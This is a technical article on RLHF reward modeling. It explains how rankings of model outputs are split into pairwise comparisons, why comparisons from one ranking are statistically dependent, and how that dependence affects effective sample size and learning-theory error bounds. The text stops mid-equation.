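# Ranking feedback in RLHF and the statistical dependence of its comparison data

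## How rankings of model outputs become training data for a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good output. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games and later to language models, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer. Finally, the first model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer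 post-training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

RLHF uses rankings in its second step. A person or an AI judge often ranks several outputs at once, and developers split each ranking into many pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking share a prompt, a judge and often a response, so they are not statistically independent. Guarantees and error bars that treat them as independent tend to be too optimistic.

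### The reward model and its loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that produces a score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built one this way for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they used it to train language models with up to 175 billion.

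The training data hold no rewards. They hold pairwise labels, each a record that one item was preferred to another, where an item is whatever the judge compares: a response to a prompt, or a stretch of an agent's behavior. To get from labels to rewards, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength s, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's share of the two strengths. With the strength written as the exponential of a reward, s(i) = exp(r(i)), this becomes

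P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)) = σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count: adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point themselves, and shifted the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero.

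Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. For each label the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

the pairwise cross-entropy. It is close to zero when the winner already scores far above the loser and 0.69 when the two are level. When the model has the order badly wrong, the loss grows roughly in step with the gap. The winner need not be a good response. As Lambert points out, it is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

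### From one ranking to six labels

Suppose a labeler reads one prompt with four responses, A to D, and ranks them B, D, A, C from best to worst. Splitting the ranking gives six labels, one for each pair of responses. The table shows how the loss is calculated for each label, using a partly trained reward model that currently gives B a reward of 2, A 1, D 0.5 and C 0.

| Pairwise label | Reward difference | Bradley–Terry probability | Loss |
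|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| B over A | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| D over A | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| D over C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The six losses add up to 2.40 and average 0.40. The label "D over A" contributes two-fifths of the total because the model scores A above D. The next training step will raise D's reward and lower A's. The six losses depend on only four rewards, and each reward affects three of the losses.

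A ranking of K items contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four items give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine responses per prompt. They divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, which keeps a prompt with nine responses from outweighing one with four. They also kept each prompt's pairs together in one training batch, because the reward model overfit when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset.

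Developers can also leave the ranking whole and give it a single probability. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze for RLHF, a judge produces a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining item. Each item's chance of being chosen is its share of the strengths still in play. For the ranking above,

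P(B, D, A, C) = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B) + s(C) + s(D)) × s(D) / (s(A) + s(C) + s(D)) × s(A) / (s(A) + s(C)).

The first factor is the chance of picking B out of all four, the second is the chance of picking D from the remaining three, and the third is the chance of picking A over C. The fourth factor is 1 because only C remains. With the rewards from the table, the first three factors are 0.58, 0.31 and 0.73, so the ranking has a probability of 0.13. If all four rewards were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of about 0.04.

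With two items, only the first factor is left. For B and D it is s(B) / (s(B) + s(D)), the Bradley–Terry probability, so the two models are the same at K = 2. For longer rankings, the two procedures give different losses. Multiplying the six Bradley–Terry probabilities in the table gives 0.09, not 0.13. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings split into pairs, while Starling 7B and 34B, two early open models trained with AI feedback, used the Plackett–Luce loss.

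### How the comparisons are collected

Many projects collect comparisons as separate pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how much an assistant should draw on what it remembers about a user. Participants saw two responses side by side and answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". After exclusions, the study had 821 judgments from 87 people. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated some of the comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases, so even a pair labeled on its own is a noisy observation. Training usually keeps only which response a person preferred and discards how strongly they preferred it.

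In conversations with several turns, labelers may give a preference at each turn, and the conversation usually continues from the response they chose. Developers can make several training prompts from one such conversation, and each later prompt contains the text of the earlier ones.

Full rankings take more work per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate each response from 1 to 7 and answer a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the responses. The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. Because a tied pair has no winner, a ranking of K responses that contains ties yields fewer than the maximum of K(K−1)/2 labels.

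A judge can also pick only the best item from a set. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several pictures per request, and according to Lambert, the companies train on the user's selection. Choosing one item from four implies three pairwise labels, the winner over each of the others, but leaves the order of those others unknown. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds the option of rejecting every response. Its formula for the choice is the first factor of the Plackett–Luce probability, with "none of these" as an extra item in the denominator. This option gives the rewards a fixed reference point, so they also indicate whether a response is acceptable.

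Developers can also derive comparisons from scores, especially with AI judges. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes three ways to question such a judge: ask it to score each response, pick the better of two, or rank the whole list. Any of the three can yield an ordering. The best-known dataset built from scores comes from *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, which gathered over a million pieces of feedback from GPT-4 on 250,000 conversations. Developers who follow its method have a judge score four responses to each prompt, then pair the best one with a random one of the other three. They keep one pair per prompt, although four distinct scores would imply six. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) have a judge grade each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and they label the response with the higher average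 as preferred.

Some recent methods label preference data without a judge. The one used for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, pairs responses from a large and a small model in the same family and labels the large model's response as the winner.

With robots and game-playing agents, the items are usually trajectory segments, which are short sequences of states and actions. The reward model scores each step, and the segment's reward is the sum of those scores. A store of N segments contains N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, far more than anyone can label, so researchers limit how many are compared. Many choose the pairs they expect to be most informative, and some draw pairs at random. Others place each new segment relative to those already judged. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this and takes its training pairs from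 the resulting ranked list.

### Why collectors ask about several items at once

Researchers collect rankings mainly to save labeling time. A labeler has to understand the prompt before judging any response, and can then judge several responses after reading it once. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to speed up collection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also says that ranking five responses takes less time than labeling all ten pairs separately. Someone who labels the pairs one by one sees each response four times, for a total of 20 views.

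AI judges make long lists cheaper still. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. The Nectar dataset shows the scale this allows. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, it has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each and 3.8 million pairwise comparisons, or 21 per prompt.

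*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) does something similar for robots. Its judge is GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images. In each query, the model ranks three, four or five frames of a simulated robot arm, drawn at random from stored footage, by how far the task has progressed. One query therefore gives 3, 6 or 10 pairs. The paper argues that asking about pairs made sense for people, who tire and may struggle to rank many similar items, but makes less sense for a model that can rank a whole list in one call. It does not assume that longer lists are better, since they are more likely to include frames that are hard to tell apart.

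*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) identifies three other drawbacks of longer lists: ties, inconsistent rankings from AI judges, and cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Not everyone has moved to long lists. Melikidze and colleagues use a single pair per prompt and concentrate on choosing it well.

It is hard to say how common each practice is at the leading laboratories. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected.

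### Counting the observations

Whether K(K−1)/2 labels are worth K(K−1)/2 observations depends on whether they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), a default assumption in most of statistics and machine learning. Data are i.i.d. when each observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. Rolls of a die are i.i.d. because every roll has the same odds and the last result carries no information about the next. Labels from rankings can easily be identically distributed without being independent. If every prompt comes from the same pool and the responses come from the same models, each label may have the same distribution as any other, even though labels from the same prompt are correlated.

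The assumption matters because developers care about how a reward model does on comparisons it has not seen. The model's empirical error is its average loss on the training data, and its generalization error is its expected loss on a new comparison from the same distribution. The empirical error is usually lower because training fits the parameters to the training labels. *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) keeps this definition of generalization error when the training examples depend on one another, and requires only that the test data be independent of the training data. For a reward model, that means testing on new prompts and new responses.

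Learning theory gives upper limits on the gap between the two errors. For i.i.d. data, these limits typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, as ordinary error bars do. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022), a survey on handling data that are not i.i.d., collects limits for data whose dependence can be represented by a graph.

Setting the sample size n to the number of pairs instead of the number of prompts makes error bars narrower, even though the rankings are the same. Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model on 33,207 prompts. If labelers ranked four responses per prompt with no ties, there would be 199,242 pairs, and counting pairs would make a 1/√n error bar about 2.4 times narrower. With nine responses per prompt, there would be 1,195,452 pairs, and the error bar would be six times narrower.

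The number of observations could be 33,000, 200,000, 1.2 million, or some other number. Statisticians would ask for the effective sample size, which is the number of independent comparisons that would give the same precision or guarantee. It depends on how statistically dependent the labels from one ranking are, and on what else they share with labels from other rankings.

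## Why comparisons from one ranking depend on each other

*Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) calls the independence of pairwise comparisons "a standard and widely adopted simplification" for the Bradley–Terry model. The paper defends the assumption for sports leagues, where each match is a separate event, and adds that theoretical work on RLHF also makes it. For example, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat each record of a prompt, two responses and a label as an i.i.d. draw in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*.

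Treating comparisons as independent is reasonable if each has its own prompt and its own judge, but much less reasonable if they come from one ranking. Ouyang and colleagues described their comparisons as "very correlated within each labeling task". This correlation has several causes, some much stronger than others.

### A ranking has no cycles

Ranking three responses, A, B and C, produces three pairwise labels. If each label could go either way regardless of the others, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. A ranking allows only 6, one for each order of the three responses. It excludes the two cycles, in which A is over B, B is over C and C is over A, or all three are reversed. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, so the label "A over C" adds no information to the other two.

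People who judge pairs one at a time produce cycles. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of statistical methods for dependent comparisons, gives one reason: items can have several relevant qualities, and a different quality may decide each comparison. A judge who writes down a single order cannot be inconsistent in this way. Cattelan similarly notes that when someone picks one item from a set, the implied comparisons with the other items never took place, so no inconsistency can appear.

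Longer rankings lose more information to the dependence between their comparisons. A label that is equally likely to go either way carries one bit, so K(K−1)/2 independent labels can carry K(K−1)/2 bits. A ranking of K items has K! possible orders, so it can carry at most log₂(K!) bits.

| Items ranked | Pairwise labels (bits if independent) | Possible orders | Most bits the ranking can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
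| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 |

A ranking of four items can hold at most about three-quarters of the information in six independent labels, and a ranking of nine can hold at most about half of the information in 36. A ranking reaches these limits only if all orders are equally likely. The figures measure information about the labels rather than the rewards, so they are not effective sample sizes.

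### Labels that share a response

Suppose a judge ranks A, B and C, which all have the same reward. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6. A beats B in three of them and beats C in three, so the labels "A beats B" and "A beats C" each have probability 1/2. If the labels were independent, both would hold with probability 1/4. But A beats both whenever it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders, so the actual probability is 1/3.

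To get the correlation, code each label as 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. The covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the variance of each label is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Therefore

correlation = (1/12) / (1/4) = 1/3.

Learning that A beat B raises the chance that A beats C from 1/2 to 2/3. The sign of the correlation depends on how the pairs are written. "A beats B" and "B beats C" are both true in only one of the six possible orders, so their correlation is −1/3.

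Ranking more responses at once does not change the correlation, because the Plackett–Luce model gives A, B and C the same relative odds in a list of nine as in a list of three. Unequal rewards do weaken it. In the earlier example, B had a reward of 2, A of 1 and D of 0.5. The chance that B beats both A and D is 0.63, compared with 0.60 if the two comparisons were independent, and the correlation is 0.18.

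Even a correlation of 1/3 has a large effect when many labels share a response. In a ranking of four equally good responses, A is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three wins. The variance of its number of wins is 1.25, compared with 0.75 for three independent labels. A's three labels therefore estimate how often it wins only as precisely as 1.8 independent labels would. In a ranking of nine, A's eight labels are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones. For a ranking of K equally good responses, the equivalent number is 3(K−1)/(K+1), which stays below 3 however long the ranking is.

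### Pairs with no response in common

A second way of writing the Plackett–Luce model shows where the correlation comes from. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents reward modeling in RLHF as a random utility model, in which a judge's impression of a response is its reward plus some noise:

u(A) = r(A) + ε(A).

The judge prefers whichever response makes the better impression. If the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then u(A) exceeds u(B) with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Sorting all the responses by u then produces a Plackett–Luce ranking.

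The label for A and B depends on ε(A) and ε(B), and the label for A and C depends on ε(A) and ε(C). If the judge overrates A, both labels are more likely to favor it. The label for C and D depends only on ε(C) and ε(D), so once the prompt and the responses are fixed, it is independent of the label for A and B, even though both come from the same ranking. For example, when the rewards are equal, "A over B" and "C over D" hold together in 6 of the 24 possible orders, which matches the probability of 1/4 expected if the labels are independent.

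The algorithm in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) saves queries by treating non-overlapping pairs from one ranking as independent comparisons. A ranking of K trajectories contains K/2 such pairs, rounded down. In principle, a judge could give several independent verdicts on the same two trajectories by ranking several copies of them at once. Wang, Liu and Jin find it improbable that a person would behave this way and suggest that the benefit may be an artifact of the Plackett–Luce model.

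They doubt the independence of the noise terms, not the Gumbel distribution. With equal rewards, any noise that makes all orders equally likely gives the correlation of 1/3 between labels that share a response. Labels for pairs with no common response are independent only if the judge's impressions of different responses are unrelated. Suppose A and C are long, and B and D are short. A judge who is impatient that day will mark down both A and C, so "B over A" will tend to occur with "D over C".

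*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies judges with connected tastes of this kind, using normally distributed noise that may be correlated between responses. The paper proves that separately collected pairwise data cannot reveal these correlations, however much of it there is. For example, when all responses have the same average reward, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Asking judges for the best of three responses does reveal the correlations. A dataset of single pairs therefore cannot settle whether non-overlapping pairs in a ranking would be independent, but a dataset of rankings provides evidence.

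### Same text, separate judgments

The calculations so far treated the texts as fixed and only the judgment as uncertain. But the prompts and responses in a training set are also sampled, and two comparisons involving A share A's text. Comparisons can depend on each other in two ways. Their inputs are dependent when the pairs share text. Their labels are dependent given the inputs when one label helps predict another even if all the texts and their true rewards are known.

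The six pairs in a ranking of four responses could instead be judged separately, each by a different person. Cattelan treats outcomes collected this way as independent, but not outcomes from one person who judges several pairs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models RLHF data as separate judgments, with an annotator picked at random for every query. The six labels are then independent given the texts. All 64 combinations of labels are possible, including 40 that contain a cycle. If the rewards are equal, each combination is equally likely, and the chance that A beats both B and C is 1/4, compared with 1/3 in a ranking. The labels for those two pairs are also no longer correlated.

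Even when different judges make the six comparisons, the comparisons still share responses. If A is unusually good, it will tend to win all three of its comparisons, so someone who does not know in advance which responses are good will see correlated labels. The correlation is zero if the responses are all equally good. It approaches 1/3 if the differences in quality are large compared with the judges' noise, because the six judges will then nearly reproduce a single ranking. In a real ranking of four responses drawn from the same model, the correlation is 1/3 whether the responses are equally good or very different. The differences in quality affect only how much of it comes from the texts and how much from the judgment.

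*Learning from Networked Examples* (Wang, Guo and Ramon, 2014) provides a framework for learning from training examples that share inputs. Each example is a group of objects, such as two documents that a search engine has to put in order. The framework assumes that each object's features are drawn independently of the others' and that, given those features, each example's label is drawn independently too. Six comparisons judged separately can satisfy both assumptions, but comparisons taken from one ranking violate the second, because their labels stay correlated even when the texts are known.

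A single judge who answers the six pairs separately falls in between. Cattelan describes models in which the judge's impression of each item carries over from pair to pair, while every comparison also has an error of its own:

z(A, B) = u(A) − u(B) + e(A, B).

The judge picks A if z is positive. The pair errors e reduce the correlation between labels and make cycles possible. If the rewards are equal and the noise is normally distributed, errors with the same variance as u(A) − u(B) reduce the correlation between two labels that share a response from 0.33 to 0.16. A ranking cannot contain such errors, because the judge orders all the responses at once.

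### The same prompt

Pairs with no response in common can still be dependent because they share a prompt, and some prompts are harder than others. If a legal question is too hard for a reward model, the model may misrank all six pairs of answers, so its losses on them will rise together.

Labelers also have to interpret the prompt, and one who misunderstands it will judge every response by the same misreading. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Different prompts can also be related, because the InstructGPT dataset could include up to 200 from one user, although the team removed prompts that shared a long opening passage.

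Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two observations from the same group. If each group has m observations and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the variance of an average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent data. This factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size.

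Recent measurements of correlation within prompts come from related kinds of data, not from preference labels. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the answers were worth 407 independent ones. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, each with an estimated chance of success. For estimating a cutoff, the calculated design effect was 30.8 and the effective sample size was 812, or about 1,300 by a second method. These groups, which average 20 and 50 observations, are much larger than a ranking's six labels. The results show that a shared prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size, but they do not give a value of ρ for preference data.

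Dependence between comparisons stops being a problem when prompts rarely repeat. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed votes from Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. The paper recalculated the standard errors to allow for any amount of correlation among votes on the same prompt. The median ratio of new to old standard errors was 1.000.

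### The same judge

A rater's tastes, moods and reading of the instructions can affect every label they give. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that when a change in raters' state shifts their preferences, it both moves the average preference in the dataset and reduces the effective sample size, because the affected labels are correlated. In its example, 1,000 raters are grouped in clusters of 200. By the design effect formula, a correlation of just 0.01 within clusters of that size would reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 raters to 334.

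In July 2026, the paper reported that the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators "has not been directly measured", so it was unknown whether the real correlation was 0.01. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) comes close to measuring it. Seven students each judged the same 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length and the other from a model without that training. The students answered six questions about each pair, including which story they preferred overall.

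The researchers then fitted 18 statistical models, one for each question in each of three matchups between AI models. Each fit estimated how much the answers varied between annotators and between story pairs. The annotator variance was larger in 12 of the 18 fits, with a median of 0.38 compared with 0.28 for story pairs. On the scale of these statistical models, a single yes-or-no choice adds a variance of about 3.29. The medians therefore correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.10 between two labels from the same annotator and 0.07 between two labels on the same pair. Each fit had 20 labels per annotator, so a correlation of 0.10 would nearly triple the variance of an average compared with independent labels.

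Seven annotators are too few for a firm conclusion. The correlation also reflects one particular taste, namely how much each annotator favored the reasoning models' stories. One annotator preferred them in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%.

The InstructGPT study offers indirect evidence that judges' individual habits matter less in more ordinary tasks. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from labelers in the training groups and 69.6% from labelers in the group left out.

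A single correlation per judge may be too simple. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' personal characteristics did little to predict how inconsistent they were in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and concluded that inconsistency depends on the annotator and the subject together. Two labels from one person may therefore be more closely correlated when they concern the same subject, as all the labels in a ranking do.

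The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that part of a judgment is temporary. "Slightly better" answers were so unstable that the researchers excluded them when testing models. Someone who ranks four responses in a few minutes is probably in the same mood throughout, so all six labels from the ranking reflect that mood. If they judged six pairs over six weeks instead, their mood would vary between labels.

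Reward models usually cannot account for this. *PEBS* (2026) points out that the standard training objective pools all annotators' labels and drops each annotator's identity.

Asking the same AI judge again adds very little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. On one benchmark, VerifyBench, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the instructions, so ten judgments gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

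Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, collected 7,200 AI ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. Repeated runs of the same setup agreed closely, with a reliability coefficient of 0.91 to 0.94. But when Kishore also counted differences between models and between instructions as error, the reliability of a single setup fell to 0.74. Adding runs improved reliability least, and spreading the ratings over several models and instructions improved it most. Six calls to one AI judge therefore provide less independent evidence than one call to each of six different judges.

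An AI judge can also have a bias that affects nearly every label. In the study of short stories, a panel of AI judges chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while human readers chose it in 55.2% of their votes. Part of the AI judges' preference was associated with sentence length.

### Pairs made from scores

When developers derive pairs from ratings, the random utility model describes the process almost literally. The judge gives each response a score, which serves as u, and the response with the higher score wins. If the judge scores A one point too high, the error favors A in every pair that includes it. As with a ranking, the resulting comparisons cannot form a cycle.

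A wrong score can affect every comparison that uses it. In the story study, the AI judges scored each story separately, and the researchers then compared the scores. Each story belonged to only one pair, so a wrong score could affect only one comparison. If developers score four responses and keep all six pairs, each score is used in three comparisons.

Adding randomness afterward does not remove the shared error. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues scored responses with an existing reward model, converted the difference between two scores into a probability, and drew a label with that probability. The draws are independent given the scores, so the labels can form cycles. But if the model scores a response too high, every label that includes the response is still too likely to favor it.

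### Drawing the dependence as a graph

Two graphs summarize these connections. In the comparison graph, each point is a response, and a line joins each pair of responses that has a comparison label. A full ranking of four responses gives four points and six lines, which form a square with both diagonals.

In the dependency graph, the points are the labels. Wang, Ramon and Guo (2017), in *Learning from networked examples in a k-partite graph*, build it by joining two examples whenever they share an object. If responses are the only shared objects that matter, the six labels have these connections:

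| Label | Joined to | Not joined to |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | C–D |
| A–C | A–B, A–D, B–C, C–D | B–D |
| A–D | A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D | B–C |
| B–C | A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D | A–D |
| B–D | A–B, A–D, B–C, C–D | A–C |
| C–D | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | A–B |

The result has the shape of an octahedron. Each of its six corners connects to every other corner except the one opposite, which makes 12 of the 15 possible lines. Mathematicians call it the line graph of the comparison graph, because each line of the comparison graph has become a point. In a ranking of K responses, the label for A and B shares A with K−2 other labels and B with another K−2, so it shares a response with 2(K−2) labels. That is 4 of the 5 other labels when K = 4, and 14 of the 35 when K = 9.

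The same pattern appears in the algebra of paired comparisons. Cattelan writes each pair as a row of numbers, with 1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest:

- A–B: (1, −1, 0, 0)
- A–C: (1, 0, −1, 0)
- B–C: (0, 1, −1, 0)
- C–D: (0, 0, 1, −1)

Multiplying two rows entry by entry and adding the results gives the sign of the correlation. The sum is 1 for A–B and A–C, −1 for A–B and B–C, and 0 for A–B and C–D. The dependency graph connects two labels exactly when the sum for their rows is not zero.

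With only shared responses, the six labels divide into three pairs of independent labels: A–B with C–D, A–C with B–D, and A–D with B–C. If sharing a prompt or judge also makes labels dependent, the graph gains the three missing lines, for a total of 15, and no two labels are independent. The added lines change the graph's fractional chromatic number, which appears directly in the error bounds for such data.

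Lines in the dependency graph can also connect comparisons from different rankings. A language model's response normally belongs to one prompt, so if shared judges are not counted as connections, the graph for a whole dataset splits into separate clusters, one per ranking. A stored segment of robot behavior can appear in many comparisons and connect labels collected weeks apart. Shared judges connect far more labels. Wang, Ramon and Guo give the example of movie ratings, where two ratings are connected if they share either the movie or the person. InstructGPT had about 40 labelers. If each had ranked an equal share of the 33,207 prompts, each labeler would connect all the labels from about 830 rankings.

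The construction assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the items' content or on the answers. Choosing the next pair based on earlier answers adds another source of dependence, which these lines do not represent.

A dependency graph also leaves out how strong each connection is. A correlation of 1/3 from a shared response and one of 0.01 from a shared judge both appear as a single line. The graph doesn't record what the labels share either. The labels A–B, A–C and A–D all involve A, while A–B, B–C and A–C have no response common to all three, but both sets form the same triangle. *Learning from Networked Examples* keeps this information by using the graph of objects instead, where the two sets look different.

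## Where learning theory for independent data breaks down

A generalization bound limits how far a reward model's average loss on its training data can be from its expected loss on new comparisons. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* notes that the standard inequalities behind these bounds do not apply to dependent data. However, the proofs of these inequalities need independence only at certain steps, and changing what counts as an observation can often restore it.

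### The steps that need independence

Suppose developers choose a reward model first and then test it on N pairwise labels. They record a 1 for each pair the model puts in the wrong order and a 0 for each pair it gets right. The average of these numbers estimates the model's error rate. If the labels are independent, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that

P(the average is off by more than t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

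The proof works with the exponential of the total number of errors, S. For any positive s and a,

P(S − E[S] ≥ a) ≤ exp(−sa) × E[exp(s(S − E[S]))],

where E means expected value. This line holds for any data. The proof then splits the expectation on the right into a product of N separate expectations, one for each label. That step requires independence.

Splitting the expectation into a product gives the wrong answer for labels from one ranking. In a ranking of four equally good responses, A is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three wins. With s = 1, the expected value of exp(A's wins) is (1 + e + e² + e³)/4 = 7.80. Multiplying three separate expectations gives ((1 + e)/2)³ = 6.43, which is too low, so a bound built on it could be false. With negatively correlated labels, the product would be too high. Dependence therefore removes the guarantee that the bound holds, although it does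 not make every bound too optimistic.

Developers choose the reward model after seeing the labels, so the proof has to cover every model that training could have produced. It therefore uses the largest gap between training error and expected error across all of them. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far this gap is likely to rise above its expected value, based on how much it can change when one observation changes and the rest stay the same. Changing one label out of N moves an average error rate by at most 1/N, so for independent labels, the probability that the largest gap exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²).

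Replacing one response in a ranking of K responses changes K−1 pairs and can flip all of their labels. With n such rankings, the average covers N = nK(K−1)/2 labels, so the replacement can move it by (K−1)/N = 2/(nK). If all nK responses are independent, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that the average exceeds its expected value by at least t. The bound is exp(−nKt²/2), the same as for nK/4 independent labels. For K = 9, each ranking counts as only 2.25 independent labels, although it contains 36 labels. Bounds based on algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one training example does, also rely on McDiarmid's inequality and have the same problem.

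McDiarmid's inequality shows that the largest gap stays near its expected value, but the proof still has to bound that expected value. The Rademacher argument uses a second dataset from the same distribution. For each observation, a coin flip determines whether to swap it with its counterpart in the second dataset. When observations are independent, these swaps leave the distribution of the data unchanged, so the expected gap can be bounded in terms of how well the candidate models can fit random coin flips, a quantity called Rademacher complexity.

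Swapping single labels from a ranking changes the distribution. Suppose one judge ranks three responses A, B, C and an imaginary second judge ranks the same responses C, B, A. Swapping only the label for A and C leaves the first dataset with "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", a cycle that no ranking can contain. If the second dataset had new responses, the swapped label would no longer share a response with the other two. Using one coin flip to decide whether to swap the whole ranking avoids both problems, because all its labels move together.

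The union bound, another common step, does not require independence. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the failures are related. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, use this to handle infinitely many possible networks by choosing a finite set of representative ones, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each, and adding up the failure probabilities. Only the Hoeffding step requires independent labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also combines Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound, in a proof about ranking responses from random preference data, and notes that the scores of different responses need not be independent.

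### What still holds for dependent labels

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent. The average loss over all the pairs in a dataset is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, provided each pair has the right distribution on its own. Plackett–Luce rankings meet this condition because the chance that A finishes above B is the same Bradley–Terry probability in a list of nine as in a list of two.

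The true rewards still minimize the expected loss. For any pair, the expected cross-entropy is the unavoidable uncertainty of the label plus a penalty for predicting the wrong probability. If A beats B 73% of the time, a model that predicts 73% has an expected loss of 0.58, and one that predicts 50% has an expected loss of 0.69. Correlations between labels do not affect this calculation. Zhu and colleagues use this argument to show that the true parameters minimize the expected loss on split rankings, even when the reward is a nonlinear function of the parameters.

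Choosing pairs by their outcome can break the condition. For example, always pairing the best response with a random other one produces a different mix of comparisons from pairing responses at random. Pooling rankings of different lengths also changes what the average measures, unless developers give every prompt the same weight, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

Estimates still converge as independent rankings accumulate, because each ranking contributes one average loss and the law of large numbers applies to those averages. Adding more responses to the same prompts does not ensure convergence, because the error from sampling only those prompts remains. Dependence changes the speed of convergence and the size of the error bars.

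### How much the extra pairs are worth

An average over all pairs of independent items is a U-statistic if the function being averaged is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two items doesn't change its value. A reward model's loss is symmetric because it depends on which response won, regardless of which one the labeler saw first.

Let v be the variance of the loss on one pair, and let c be the correlation between the losses on two pairs that share an item. Pairs with no item in common are uncorrelated because the items are independent. Each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs shares an item with 2(K−2) others, so

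variance of the average = v × [1 + 2(K−2)c] / [K(K−1)/2],

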